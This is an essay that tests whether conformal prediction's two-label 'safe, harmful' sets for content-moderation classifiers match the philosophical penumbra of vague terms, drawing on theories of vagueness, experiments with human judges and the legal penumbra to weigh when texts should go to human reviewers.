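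Suppose there are three acceptable ways to sharpen "harmful" for sleep plans, with cut-offs at 5, 4.5 and 4 hours a night, and that a plan is safe if it is not harmful. A plan for 3 hours is harmful on all three, so "this plan is harmful" is true. A plan for 4 hours and 15 minutes is harmful on two and safe on one, so "this plan is harmful" and "this plan is safe" are each neither true nor false. But "this plan is safe or harmful" is true, because one of the two labels applies on each sharpening.

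Fine's main argument concerns penumbral connection, his term for logical relations between sentences about borderline cases. He imagines a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the words makes both apply. "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, because some ways make both apply and others don't. Both sentences join two indefinite parts, but only the first is false, so the truth of the whole cannot depend only on how true each part is.

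For a supervaluationist, "this plan is safe or harmful" can be true even when neither "this plan is safe" nor "this plan is harmful" is true. In this respect it resembles a two-label set, and it also rules out neither label. But the sentence is just as true of a plan that isn't borderline, such as a plan for one hour, so a supervaluationist identifies borderline cases by checking that neither shorter sentence is true. Conformal prediction also returns both labels when it can't exclude either, but the reason may be a poor classifier.

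A borderline text has no true label, so if its set contains only "harmful", it is neither true nor false that the set is right. Suppose 86 percent of sets are right on every sharpening of "harmful", 6 percent are wrong on every sharpening, and the other 8 percent are one-label sets for borderline texts. Coverage is then between 86 and 94 percent, depending on the sharpening, so the platform cannot truthfully promise 90 percent.

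A developer could solve this by calibrating on several acceptable versions of the rule. Annotators would label the calibration texts under each version, and the developer would compute a threshold for each and use the largest. If the thresholds were 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the system would use 0.70 and give both labels to every text that scores from 0.30 to 0.70. With an error level of 0.10, coverage would be at least 90 percent on each version. But the misses could fall on different texts, so in the sleep example, where each version is stricter than the next, as few as 80 percent of texts might have sets that are right on all three versions.

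A more demanding approach counts a text as covered only if its set contains every label that any version gives it, so a borderline text needs both labels. The nonconformity of a calibration text is then the highest of its values for those labels. For example, a borderline text with a score of 0.45 has a value of 0.55 for "harmful" and 0.45 for "safe", so its nonconformity is 0.55. The usual ranking argument still works with these values.

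If giving a borderline text only one label counts as a miss, the guarantee can require two-label sets for some texts in the penumbra. Suppose 10 percent of all sets may miss. If borderline texts make up 20 percent of the stream, at least half of them must get both labels, even if every miss falls on them. If they make up only 5 percent, all of them can get a single label. Clear texts can get both labels too, because the guarantee does not limit unnecessary labels.

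It is hard to say which sharpenings of "harmful", or ways of making it precise, are acceptable. A cut-off of six and a half hours would be absurd, but it isn't obvious whether one of five and a half hours is acceptable, so "acceptable" is vague too. Critics also object that supervaluationism counts "There is a minute at which the plan becomes harmful" as true, because it is true on every acceptable sharpening, while denying that it is true of any particular minute that the plan becomes harmful then.

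Fine later moved away from the idea that a single case can be borderline on its own. According to the encyclopedia, his 2020 view is that anyone who goes through the sleep plans one by one must suspend judgement somewhere, but there is no particular plan at which they must do so. Labels for individual texts could not record this kind of vagueness, which belongs to the whole series.

### Theories on which both labels apply

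Other philosophers think that in a borderline case, a sentence and its negation are both true, rather than neither. In *Paraconsistent Vagueness*, Hyde and Colyvan (2008) defend theories on which "the apple is red" and "the apple is not red" are both true of a reddish-yellow apple. In classical logic, such a pair would imply every other sentence, so these theories use a paraconsistent logic, which blocks that inference.

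Subvaluationism, a paraconsistent theory, uses the same sharpenings as Fine but counts a sentence as true if it holds on at least one of them. It is then true that the plan for 4 hours and 15 minutes is harmful, and also true that it is safe. But "The plan is safe and harmful" is not true, because no single sharpening makes both labels apply. Other paraconsistent theories also accept the combined sentence.

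On these theories, a conjunctive set of both labels would describe a borderline text correctly. A prediction set is disjunctive, though, so it can contain both labels without meaning that both apply. Empty sets are also a problem for anyone who reads the set as a description of the text. In the worked example, a text with a score of 0.45 gets both labels at an error level of 0.10 and neither at 0.30. On that reading, the text would go from being both safe and harmful to being neither, only because the operator changed the error level.

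"Coverage" also becomes ambiguous, because a borderline text now has two true labels. If a set needs to contain only one of them, any one-label set for a borderline text is correct. Borderline texts would then be the easiest to cover, and calibration would give no reason to assign them both labels. If a set needs to contain all the true labels, the developer can use the demanding approach described for supervaluationism. That approach works the same way whether a borderline text has two true labels or none, as long as annotators can mark it as borderline.

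Hyde and Colyvan also revise the usual idea that we can't know whether a borderline case is red. In their view, we can know that a borderline apple is red and that it is not red, but not that only one of these is true. An annotator who ticked both boxes would then be reporting what they know, and having to choose one would make them leave out part of it.

### What people say about borderline cases

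Many philosophers have thought it obvious that nobody could sensibly call a man "tall and not tall". Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, tested this with 76 undergraduates at Simon Fraser University. The students saw a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet 6 inches, and judged four statements about each man as true or false, or answered "can't tell". The table shows the answers for the man who was 5 feet 11 inches.

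| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The students agreed most often with "tall and not tall" and "neither tall nor not tall" when judging this man, so they were not accepting odd sentences at random. Only 3.9 percent of them called both "tall" and "not tall" true when the two statements came separately. Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", 22 also accepted "neither tall nor not tall".

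Alxatib and Pelletier explain this by distinguishing two senses of "tall". A man is tall in the strict sense if he is tall on every sharpening, and in the loose sense if he is tall on at least one. Listeners normally choose the strict sense because it is more informative, so they reject both "tall" and "not tall" for a borderline man. But nobody can be both tall and not tall in the strict sense, so listeners interpret "tall and not tall" in the loose sense, in which it describes exactly the borderline men.

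The loose and strict senses work much like low and high error levels. The same borderline text can get both labels at a low error level and neither at a high one. But the students accepted both descriptions of the man at once, while a prediction set can match only one of them.

The experiment was partly a reply to Bonini and colleagues (1999), who had asked 652 Italian students about vague words. Some students gave the smallest height at which it is true to call a man tall, and others gave the greatest height at which it is false. In one trial, the averages were 178.3 and 167.2 centimetres, a gap of 11 centimetres. Bonini and colleagues argued that the gap arises because people don't know where the sharp boundary lies and would rather leave a man unclassified than misclassify him. Alxatib and Pelletier object that such cautious people should have chosen "can't tell" much more often, and should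 have rejected "tall and not tall".

Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, found similar results with a different word, "near". He showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square, with the circle closer to the square in each successive pair. Each student rated one of four sentences for all seven pairs, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The sentences included "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square" and "The circle both is and isn't near the square".

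Just over half of the students (76) agreed most with the sentence for a pair somewhere in the middle. No pair's average rating exceeded 4.1, because students disagreed about which pair was the best borderline case. Each student's highest rating was 5.3 on average, and most commonly 7, or full agreement. Only 14 students gave every pair a 1, as someone who rejects all contradictions would.

The students may have changed what they meant by "near" mid-sentence. Ripley tested one version of this explanation with the shorter sentences, which contain "near the square" only once, leaving less room for a change of meaning. Students agreed with them just as much. He concludes that two explanations remain plausible. Either the contradictions are true, or "near" has a fixed meaning but people apply it by a standard that shifts as they judge each half of the sentence.

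Both experiments used simple words and showed people everything relevant, so their results may not carry over to "harmful". But they do show that yes-or-no answers can miss much of what people think about a case. On "he is tall", the students split almost evenly, as annotators might over a disputed comment. Yet 53 of the 76 (70 percent) accepted at least one of the two statements that describe him as a borderline case. An annotation form with a third option could reveal this kind of agreement, which looks like conflict when annotators must choose between "safe" and "harmful".

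The results also suggest a risk in showing moderators both labels. People readily use "both" to describe a borderline case, so a moderator could take "safe, harmful" as a description of the comment, when it means only that the software could not rule out either label.

### Why a score of 0.5 is not half-truth

Degree theories assign sentences truth values between 0 and 1. "This plan is harmful" might be 0.5 true of a plan to sleep four and a half hours. A classifier's score also runs from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the sentence is half true.

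A classifier's score for "harmful" can differ from the degree to which it is true that a request is harmful. Suppose half the people who send the request about the lock own the door and the other half are burglars. A score of 0.5 is then exactly right, even though each request is either entirely harmless or entirely harmful. With the sleep plan, we may know every relevant fact and still think it only half true that the plan is harmful. If most annotators call such plans harmful, a classifier trained on majority votes could still give this one a score of 0.97.

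Probabilities and degrees of truth also combine differently. In the usual degree theory, an "and" sentence is as true as its less true part, and an "or" sentence is as true as its truer part.

| Sentence | Probability, if each label has 0.5 | Degree of truth, if each label has 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The text is safe and harmful | 0 | 0.5 |
| The text is safe or harmful | 1 | 0.5 |

A two-label set always contains the true label, so "safe or harmful" has a probability of 1. Under the usual degree theory, adding the second label for a half-harmful text would achieve nothing, because "safe or harmful" would be no truer than "harmful". The encyclopedia presents a similar objection using height. Someone unsure whether a man is tall can safely say that he is tall or of average height, but the usual rule makes this statement no truer than the truer of its two parts.

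The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz used other rules, which avoid this result. As Dubois and colleagues set them out, the value of an "or" sentence is the sum of the two values, up to a maximum of 1. The matching rule for "and" adds the two values and subtracts 1. "Safe or harmful" is then fully true and "safe and harmful" fully false, but "harmful and harmful" is also fully false of a half-harmful text. No choice of rules avoids both problems while keeping degrees between 0 and 1.

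Ripley's results also fit poorly with the usual degree theory, on which a contradiction is at most half true. That would correspond to a rating of 4, but the students' highest ratings averaged 5.3. A degree theorist could reply that people choose 7 because they are fully confident that the contradiction is half true, but then it would be unclear how to measure degrees of truth with such a scale.

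Égré comes closer to linking scores with vagueness. He writes that vagueness remains in machine classifiers when classes have close scores, when even the most probable class has a low probability, and when somebody has to choose a threshold. Choosing a threshold does resemble drawing a line through a penumbra, since the choice partly depends on the consequences of each decision. Close scores are weaker evidence of vagueness, because they can also come from missing facts or poor training.

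A platform that accepts degrees of harm could ask annotators to rate severity and train a model to predict the rating. The width of a conformal interval would then help distinguish a half-harmful text from one that the model cannot rate reliably, as it would with predicted shares of annotators.

### Vagueness as a pattern in how people speak

Some accounts locate vagueness in speakers' disagreement about when a word applies. The French mathematician Émile Borel argued in 1907 that speakers can apply a vague word differently, and that probability is needed to represent this. In 1937, the philosopher Max Black proposed consistency profiles, which describe a vague word by how consistently people apply it to different cases. Dubois and colleagues see these profiles as a forerunner of fuzzy sets. Psychologists have since estimated membership in a fuzzy set by asking people whether a word applies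 and taking the share who say yes.

Égré illustrates Borel's idea with "tall". Suppose the height at which people start to call a man tall follows a bell curve with an average of 180 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5. Then about 16 percent of people would apply the word to a man of 175 centimetres, 50 percent to a man of 180, and 84 percent to a man of 185. The share rises smoothly with height, although each person may have a sharp cut-off.

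This account most closely matches the data that platforms already collect. If 11 of 20 annotators call a comment toxic, their split is direct evidence of where the comment lies in the penumbra. Calibration can use the whole distribution of annotators' labels, so the comment doesn't need a single true label. How well a two-label set fits the penumbra then depends on how well the classifier predicts the split and on the error level.

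An even split can still arise either because annotators hold firm but opposing views or because each is undecided and answers almost at random. Égré cites research in which people disagreed about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and individuals also answered inconsistently. A platform could distinguish the two cases by asking the same annotators again a month later. Nearly all will repeat their answers if their views are firm, but about half will change them if they are choosing at random.

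Toxicity is also harder to place on a scale than height. Anyone who calls a man of 180 centimetres tall should also call a man of 185 tall, so people's cut-offs can be put in order. But one annotator may object to swearing in a comment and another to contempt. Two comments can each divide annotators evenly, with different people objecting to each, and neither is closer to being harmful than the other. Dubois and colleagues note that such an ordering is rare when judgements come from different people, although a fuzzy set can still approximate their judgements.

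Usage accounts do not settle what an official should do when the community is divided. A platform that follows the majority sides with 11 annotators against 9, but the count alone is not a justification for that rule.

### Judgement in the legal penumbra

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart dealt with that problem in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. It clearly applies to a car but may or may not apply to bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called these doubtful cases the penumbra of the rule. He argued that a judge cannot deduce the answer in such cases from the meaning of "vehicle" and must take responsibility for a decision, for example by considering what the rule is for.

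Escalation similarly passes a comment from software, which applies a learned pattern, to a person, who can consider the purpose of a rule and answer for the result. This works under any of the theories, because the comment needs a decision whether it has one hidden true label, no true label, or both.

The encyclopedia describes an argument that judges have no special ability to resolve borderline cases, since a judge is no better than anyone else at finding out whether a truly borderline case is drunk driving. Hrafn Asgeirsson accepts this but argues that someone who knows what the lawmakers intended can better answer a different question, whether the case should count as drunk driving. The useful question for a moderator is therefore whether the platform should treat a borderline comment as harmful. Answering it requires knowing the policy, which outside annotators may not.

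Irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, can also affect forced decisions on borderline cases. Diana Raffman and two psychologists confirmed an order effect in an experiment where people classified series of similar items. Once people switched from one category to the next, they tended to keep using the new one, so they classified some items differently when they went back through the series. A moderator who works down from the most harmful comments may therefore call more of the middle ones harmful than one who starts with the safest. Showing comments in random order would reduce this effect.

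The encyclopedia mentions a lottery as a more radical remedy, with odds based on how close each case is to a clear one. A lottery would remove the influence of mood and order, but a platform would delete one comment, keep an almost identical one, and could give neither user a reason.

If reviewers decide borderline cases instead of discovering their labels, their answers change what later calibration measures. A decision to treat plans for less than four and a half hours of sleep as harmful makes "harmful" more precise on that platform. Later texts about such plans then have a true label under the platform's rule, even if they had none in ordinary language. Coverage of those labels measures how well the system follows the platform's precedents.

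A platform that escalated only two-label sets would still leave many of these decisions to software, because the plain classifier gave a single label to most of the ambiguous comments in Villate-Castillo and colleagues' experiment.

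## Whether two-label sets and penumbras have the same members and edges

The case for treating texts with two-label sets as the penumbra of "harmful" has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Competent speakers divide over borderline texts.
2. A classifier trained on their labels learns this division and gives borderline texts scores in the middle of the range.
3. Calibration turns middle scores into two-label sets.
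4. Therefore, two-label sets mark the penumbra.

Some researchers use the size of a prediction set as a measure of ambiguity. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) averages set size across several models to estimate how hard a text is to label. *Resolving Ambiguity in Composed Image Retrieval via Calibrated Interaction* (2026) describes an image search system that uses set size as its "ambiguity signal" and asks the user to clarify when the set is too large. Asking makes sense in a search because the user knows which image they want, but there may be nobody who knows the right label for a borderline comment.

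The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because they would show that borderline texts get both labels but not that only borderline texts do.

### Do speakers divide over borderline texts, and only over those?

Several philosophers connect vagueness with a lack of agreement. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, calls the claim that a word has borderline cases "partly a sociological claim". It predicts that people who know the word will not give verdicts that form a sharp line. Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, defines vagueness roughly as speakers' failure to reach a certain kind of consensus about a term. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, Wright and Stewart Shapiro think that one competent speaker can apply a word to a borderline case and another refuse to, without either being at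 fault. If so, annotators can split 11 to 9 without any of them being mistaken.

People can also disagree about a text that is not borderline. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, point out that "harmful" is ambiguous as well as vague, because it can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. If a post truthfully reports that a restaurant failed a hygiene inspection, annotators thinking of reputational harm may call it harmful, while those thinking of physical harm may call it safe, and both groups may find the case clear.

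A speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but this doesn't settle a borderline case. A platform can therefore ask annotators about each kind of harm separately. If they then agree, their original disagreement came from ambiguity. If they still disagree about emotional harm, for example, vagueness becomes a likelier explanation.

### Does the classifier learn the division?

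Majority-vote training labels don't record how divided the annotators were, and language models used as classifiers have other problems. *VAQUUM* (2025) compares people's judgements of vague words such as "few" and "many" with those of models that process images and text. The models followed human patterns to some extent, but how closely depended on the testing method.

*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether language models can identify what an automatic verifier of AI agents can check. In disputed cases, the models confidently gave opposite answers, and the same model could reverse its answer when the wording changed but the meaning did not. If these cases were simply ambiguous, the models should all have had low confidence. The paper concedes that some disputed cases have no right answer and argues that a confident label is meaningless for those.

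Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related problem they call ambiguity collapse, in which a model applies only one of a term's several legitimate interpretations. Borderline cases can then get a definite label that hides the doubt about them. A conformal method that relies on such a model's scores could return "harmful" alone for a comment that divides readers evenly.

The measured link between prediction sets and human disagreement is weak. On Civil Comments, the correlation was at most about 0.28. Walls and colleagues cite Hagos and Lundström (2025), who compared set sizes with human annotations on several datasets with overlapping classes and found a weak or very weak correlation.

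### Texts that belong to one group but not the other

A crude insult in Faroese can get both labels without being a borderline case of "harmful". A classifier trained on almost no Faroese might give it a score of 0.45, which puts both labels in its prediction set at an error level of 0.10. Yet every Faroese speaker would call the insult abusive. The doubt comes only from the classifier's limits, and a single Faroese reader could resolve it.

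Suppose 12 of 20 annotators call a sarcastic English comment harmful. The classifier has seen thousands of similar comments, most of which a majority of annotators called harmful, and gives this one a score of 0.95 for "harmful". Its prediction set contains only "harmful", although the comment is a good candidate for a borderline case.

A defender of the correspondence could reply that both examples depend on a poor classifier or the wrong training labels. With a perfect classifier, the score would equal the share of competent speakers who would call the text harmful. The Faroese insult would score close to 1 and the sarcastic comment about 0.6.

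But the prediction sets would still depend on the thresholds. With the thresholds from the worked example, texts that score from 0.30 to 0.55 get both labels. A text that 45 percent of speakers call harmful would get both, while the sarcastic comment would still get only "harmful", even though 40 percent of speakers disagree. The developer could choose a lower error level so that the comment gets both labels, but the meaning of "harmful" does not determine which error level is right.

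### Changing the sets without changing the word

A text's prediction set can change even if the text and the way people use "harmful" stay the same. Raising the error level can turn a two-label set into an empty one, as it did for the text with a score of 0.45. A new version of the classifier might score the same text 0.20 and give it the single label "safe".

The mix of calibration texts also affects which comments get both labels. Suppose a platform uses one threshold for both labels. Calibrating on comments from a cookery forum gives a threshold of 0.55, so scores from 0.45 to 0.55 get both labels. The platform then adds calibration comments from a gaming forum, where the classifier makes more mistakes, and the threshold rises to 0.70. A cookery comment with a score of 0.35 used to get only "safe" and now gets both labels because of the classifier's mistakes on gaming comments.

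One reply is that penumbras change too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Delia Graff Fara thought that every vague word depends on the speaker's interests, much as a dandelion is a weed to someone tending a lawn but a crop to a farmer who grows it. Scott Soames argues in *Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003) that speakers may adjust a word's boundaries as they talk. If someone calls a borderline shade "blue" and the others go along with it, the word covers that shade and similar ones in that conversation. Similarly, a remark that is borderline on a debating forum may be clearly harmful on a forum for ten-year-olds.

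This reply shows that a penumbra need not be fixed. The error level can even reflect a platform's purpose, since a children's site may want to miss fewer harmful texts. But changing the error level differs from changing the standard for "harmful". A stricter standard moves the whole penumbra towards milder remarks, so some borderline remarks become clearly harmful and some safe ones become borderline. A lower error level widens the two-label band in both directions. It adds "safe" to some sets that contained only "harmful", and it never reduces a two-label set to "harmful" alone.

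Specifying the context also does not remove the penumbra. According to the encyclopedia, "tall" still has borderline cases when it means "tall for an eighteenth-century French man". "Harmful to ten-year-olds on this forum" has them too. Even with that standard fixed, two engineers could run the same classifier at different error levels and get different prediction sets for the same remark.

### A series from mild criticism to open insult

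Two-label sets and penumbras also have different edges. Imagine 101 remarks about a colleague's report, numbered from 0 to 100. Remark 0 mentions a typing error, remark 100 is an open insult, and each remark is slightly harsher than the one before. Philosophers call this a sorites series. It leads to a paradox because remark 0 is safe, and if a single step can never turn a safe remark into a harmful one, the open insult must be safe too.

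Suppose the classifier scores remark 0 at 0.00, remark 1 at 0.01 and so on up to remark 100 at 1.00. With the thresholds from the worked example, remarks 0 to 29 get "safe", remarks 30 to 55 get both labels, and remarks 56 to 100 get "harmful". The prediction set changes at exactly two places. But a reader going through the remarks would struggle to name the first doubtful one, and would find it odd if remark 29 were clearly safe and remark 30 borderline.

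Wright quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett's argument that a new word cannot remove this difficulty. If we introduced "eminence" for anything that is neither definitely a hill nor definitely a mountain, some things would be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences. Many philosophers conclude that borderline cases have their own borderline cases, and they call this higher-order vagueness. Fine gives the example of Herbert, a borderline case of a bald man, and James, who has slightly fewer hairs and may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

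Fine writes this with an operator D for "definitely". It is indefinite whether James is bald if he is neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald:

I(A) = not D(A) and not D(not A)

If it is also indefinite whether I(A) is true, James is a second-order borderline case, written I(I(A)). The same step can be repeated without limit, and Fine thinks it would be unreasonable for the orders to stop suddenly.

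Some middle groups have sharp edges. In an example that Wright takes from John Foster, an object counts as a pearl if it has a certain composition and appearance and formed naturally in an oyster. Anything without that composition and appearance is not a pearl. Artificial pearls have both but did not form naturally, so neither rule determines whether they are pearls. If we line up natural, artificial and plastic pearls, the middle group begins and ends at exact places.

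Two-label sets resemble the artificial pearls, because two exact rules, one for each label, create the middle group.

### Philosophers who deny higher-order vagueness

The difference in edges would matter less if higher-order vagueness did not exist. Diana Raffman observes that people do not ordinarily talk about "borderline borderline cases". Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that repeating the word is confusing but meaningful, and that "borderline" can itself produce a sorites series. Raffman also offers evidence that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that speakers never have to call a case borderline. Sayball (2009) argues in *Supervaluationism, Penumbral Connections, and the Nature of Higher-Order Vagueness* that the higher orders come from philosophers' analysis of vagueness and are not a feature of ordinary language.

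Wright mainly argues against the idea that higher orders of borderline cases explain why a series seems to have no abrupt change. According to that idea, a group of doubtful remarks separates the safe ones from the harmful ones, a smaller group separates the safe ones from the doubtful ones, and so on. But the series has only 101 remarks, and each new group has to fit into a shorter stretch than the last, so the remarks run out before every boundary has a group between its two sides.

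Wright thinks that people who call a remark borderline are reporting that opinions about it are weak and unstable. They are judging people's reactions, whereas someone who calls a remark harmful is judging the remark itself. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat borderline cases as a third kind, the way purple is a third colour between red and blue, and that it makes no sense to look for a vague boundary between harmful remarks and borderline ones.

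Accepting this argument would not show that two-label sets match penumbras. Wright denies that we have any settled concept that picks out the borderline cases, so there would be no group with sharp edges for the sets to match. His view does support collecting better data about annotators, since evidence that their opinions of a text are weak and unstable would be direct evidence that the text is borderline.

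Wright also gives a reason to be careful about adding a "borderline" option to an annotation form. He imagines a child sorting toy bricks into a red bin and a blue bin. The child puts many reddish purple bricks in the red bin, but would move them if given a purple bin. Annotators given a "borderline" option would probably also move some comments they used to call safe or harmful. The old labels would then cover fewer comments, and the platform would need to recalibrate.

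### Grades instead of edges

A defender of the correspondence can also reply that the sharp edges appear only when the developer chooses an error level. Before that, the method gives each label a conformal p-value by comparing the text with the calibration texts that have that label. The prediction set then includes every label whose p-value is above the error level. Qian and colleagues used the same measure, the conformal p-value, to detect unfamiliar jailbreak prompts.

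Suppose the text with a score of 0.45 has a p-value of 0.20 for "harmful" and 0.25 for "safe". It gets both labels at any error level below 0.20, only "safe" from 0.20 up to 0.25, and neither label from 0.25 upwards. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the larger p-value, here 0.25, the text's credibility. They define its confidence as one minus the lowest error level at which it gets a single label, so its confidence is 0.80.

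The p-value for "harmful" rises in steps along the series of remarks, while the p-value for "safe" falls. Each step is a multiple of 0.05 with 19 calibration texts per label, but steps can be as small as 0.001 with 999, which makes the change almost smooth.

Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Fuzzy Prediction Sets*, build this kind of grading into the sets. Their method gives each label a degree of exclusion from 0 (fully included) to 1 (fully excluded), and guarantees that the true label's degree is at most α on average. Dividing a label's degree by α gives the strength of the evidence against it. With α at 0.05, a degree of 0.5 gives 0.5/0.05 = 10, which amounts to excluding the label at an error level of 1/10. Full exclusion gives 20, or an error level of 1/20.

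These grades are still exact numbers, and a penumbra may not have exact grades either. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objected similarly to theories with many degrees of truth: "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The encyclopedia suggests the reply that a polygon becomes a better model of a circle as it gains sides, although none of them is curved. This is a reasonable defence of the grades for a platform that only needs a useful model of the penumbra.

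A more serious problem is that the grades measure evidence from the calibration texts. The Faroese insult has the same score as a doubtful English comment, so it gets the same p-values. Grading makes membership in the two-label group a matter of degree, but the group still includes texts that aren't borderline.

### Connections between remarks

Judgements about borderline cases also depend on one another. Sayball gives the example of a 500-dollar gift. If it is expensive, any gift that costs more is expensive too, even if both are borderline. This is one of the penumbral connections that Fine described.

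Suppose remark A is "This report is lazy" and remark B is "This report is lazy, and so are you". B is plainly worse than A, so A cannot be harmful while B is safe. If each remark gets its own two-label set, however, the sets leave four combinations open:

| Remark A | Remark B | Possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Yes |
| Safe | Harmful | Yes |
| Harmful | Harmful | Yes |
| Harmful | Safe | No |

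Separate sets can produce the impossible combination directly. If the classifier wrongly scored A at 0.60 and B at 0.25, A's set would contain only "harmful" and B's only "safe".

A developer could avoid this by treating the two remarks as one item with four possible labels. The calibration set would consist of pairs in which one remark is plainly worse than the other, with each remark used only once. The method would calculate a threshold for the pairs, include every combination of labels that passes it, and then delete "A harmful, B safe". If the calibration pairs and new pairs are exchangeable and the true labels always follow the order, the deletion never removes the right answer, so coverage stays the same. If annotators' labels contradict the order in 1 percent of pairs, coverage falls by at most one percentage point.

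A simpler method is to combine the two separate sets and delete the impossible combination. But two sets that each miss the true label 10 percent of the time could together miss at least one label for 20 percent of pairs. To guarantee 90 percent coverage of pairs, the developer would have to build each set with an error level of 5 percent.

The benefit grows with the number of remarks. In the series, 26 remarks have two-label sets, so there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, ways to label them. Only 27 of these fit the order, one for each place where the line between safe and harmful could fall. A reviewer who started with the middle remark and halved the remaining range each time could label all 26 with at most five decisions. Real comments rarely form such a neat order, but a platform could use the same idea for edited versions of one post.

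Sets of this kind preserve a connection that separate sets do not, but they do not show that a remark is borderline, because the same connection holds between clear cases and between cases that are doubtful only because a fact is missing. In a related criticism, Sayball argues that Fine's notion of penumbral connection is too broad because it includes logical truths that do not depend on vagueness.

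### When a two-label set is evidence of a borderline case

Although the correspondence fails, a two-label set can still make it more likely that a text is borderline. It is better evidence under these conditions:

- Annotators saw the context that the text needs and used the same sense of "harmful".
- The developer trained and calibrated the classifier on individual annotators' labels.
- The text resembles the training texts, so that its middle score does not come from an unfamiliar language or topic.
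- The incoming texts and the platform's rules have not changed since calibration.
- The calibration set is large enough for the method to exclude labels at the chosen error level.

A result in *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) supports part of the argument under these conditions. It applies to error levels below 0.5 and treats an empty set as if it contained one label. With two possible labels, it implies that

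average number of labels per set ≥ exp(H − h(α))

whenever H is larger than h(α). H is the entropy of a text's label, averaged over all texts, on a scale where an even split counts as about 0.69 instead of 1. The other term, h(α), is the entropy of an event with probability α. Labels that are hard to predict from the text therefore force the method to return more two-label sets.

Suppose half of all texts divide people evenly and everyone agrees on the label for the other half. H is then 0.347, and h(0.10) is 0.325, so the average set has at least 1.02 labels and at least 2 percent of texts get both. Counting errors directly gives a higher minimum. A single label for an evenly divided text is wrong half the time, so with an error level of 0.10, at most 20 percent of all texts can be evenly divided and get only one label. The remaining evenly divided texts, which are 30 percent of all texts,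 must get both.

Neither calculation shows which texts get both labels. H also rises when a text lacks a fact that annotators need to label it, so missing facts can force two-label sets just as vagueness can.

How likely a text with both labels is to be borderline depends on how common borderline texts are and how often borderline and other texts get both labels. Suppose 10 percent of texts are borderline, and 60 percent of those and 15 percent of the others get both labels. Of 1,000 texts, 60 borderline ones and 135 others would then have both labels, so only 31 percent of the texts with both labels would be borderline, about three times their share of all texts. If 80 percent of borderline texts and 5 percent of the others got both labels, that figure would be 64 percent. A platform could estimate its own figures by randomly sampling texts with one label and with two, and asking a large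 panel to judge them with the full context.

### Justifying escalation without the correspondence

A platform can have good reasons to escalate texts with two-label sets even if most are not borderline. It needs such reasons because a two-label set does not by itself determine what to do with a text. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes the best way for a decision-maker to use a prediction set as "underdefined".

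The simplest reason to review comments with both labels is that mistakes can cost more than the reviews that prevent them. Suppose a wrong decision costs a platform as much as ten reviews, the classifier's preferred label is wrong on 41 percent of these comments, as it was on Civil Comments, and reviewers are wrong on 20 percent. Reviewing 100 of them would then prevent 21 mistakes, which would have cost as much as 210 reviews. The calculation is the same whether the comments are vague, lack context or are in Faroese, provided the reviewers can read Faroese.

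Another reason to involve people in decisions about borderline comments does not depend on accuracy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that institutions usually settle the meaning of unclear terms through recognisable procedures, with traceable reasons and identifiable authors, so that people can contest the result. A language model's verdict typically lacks these safeguards. This reason applies equally to the sarcastic comment with a score of 0.95, which a platform would remove without review if it escalated only two-label sets.
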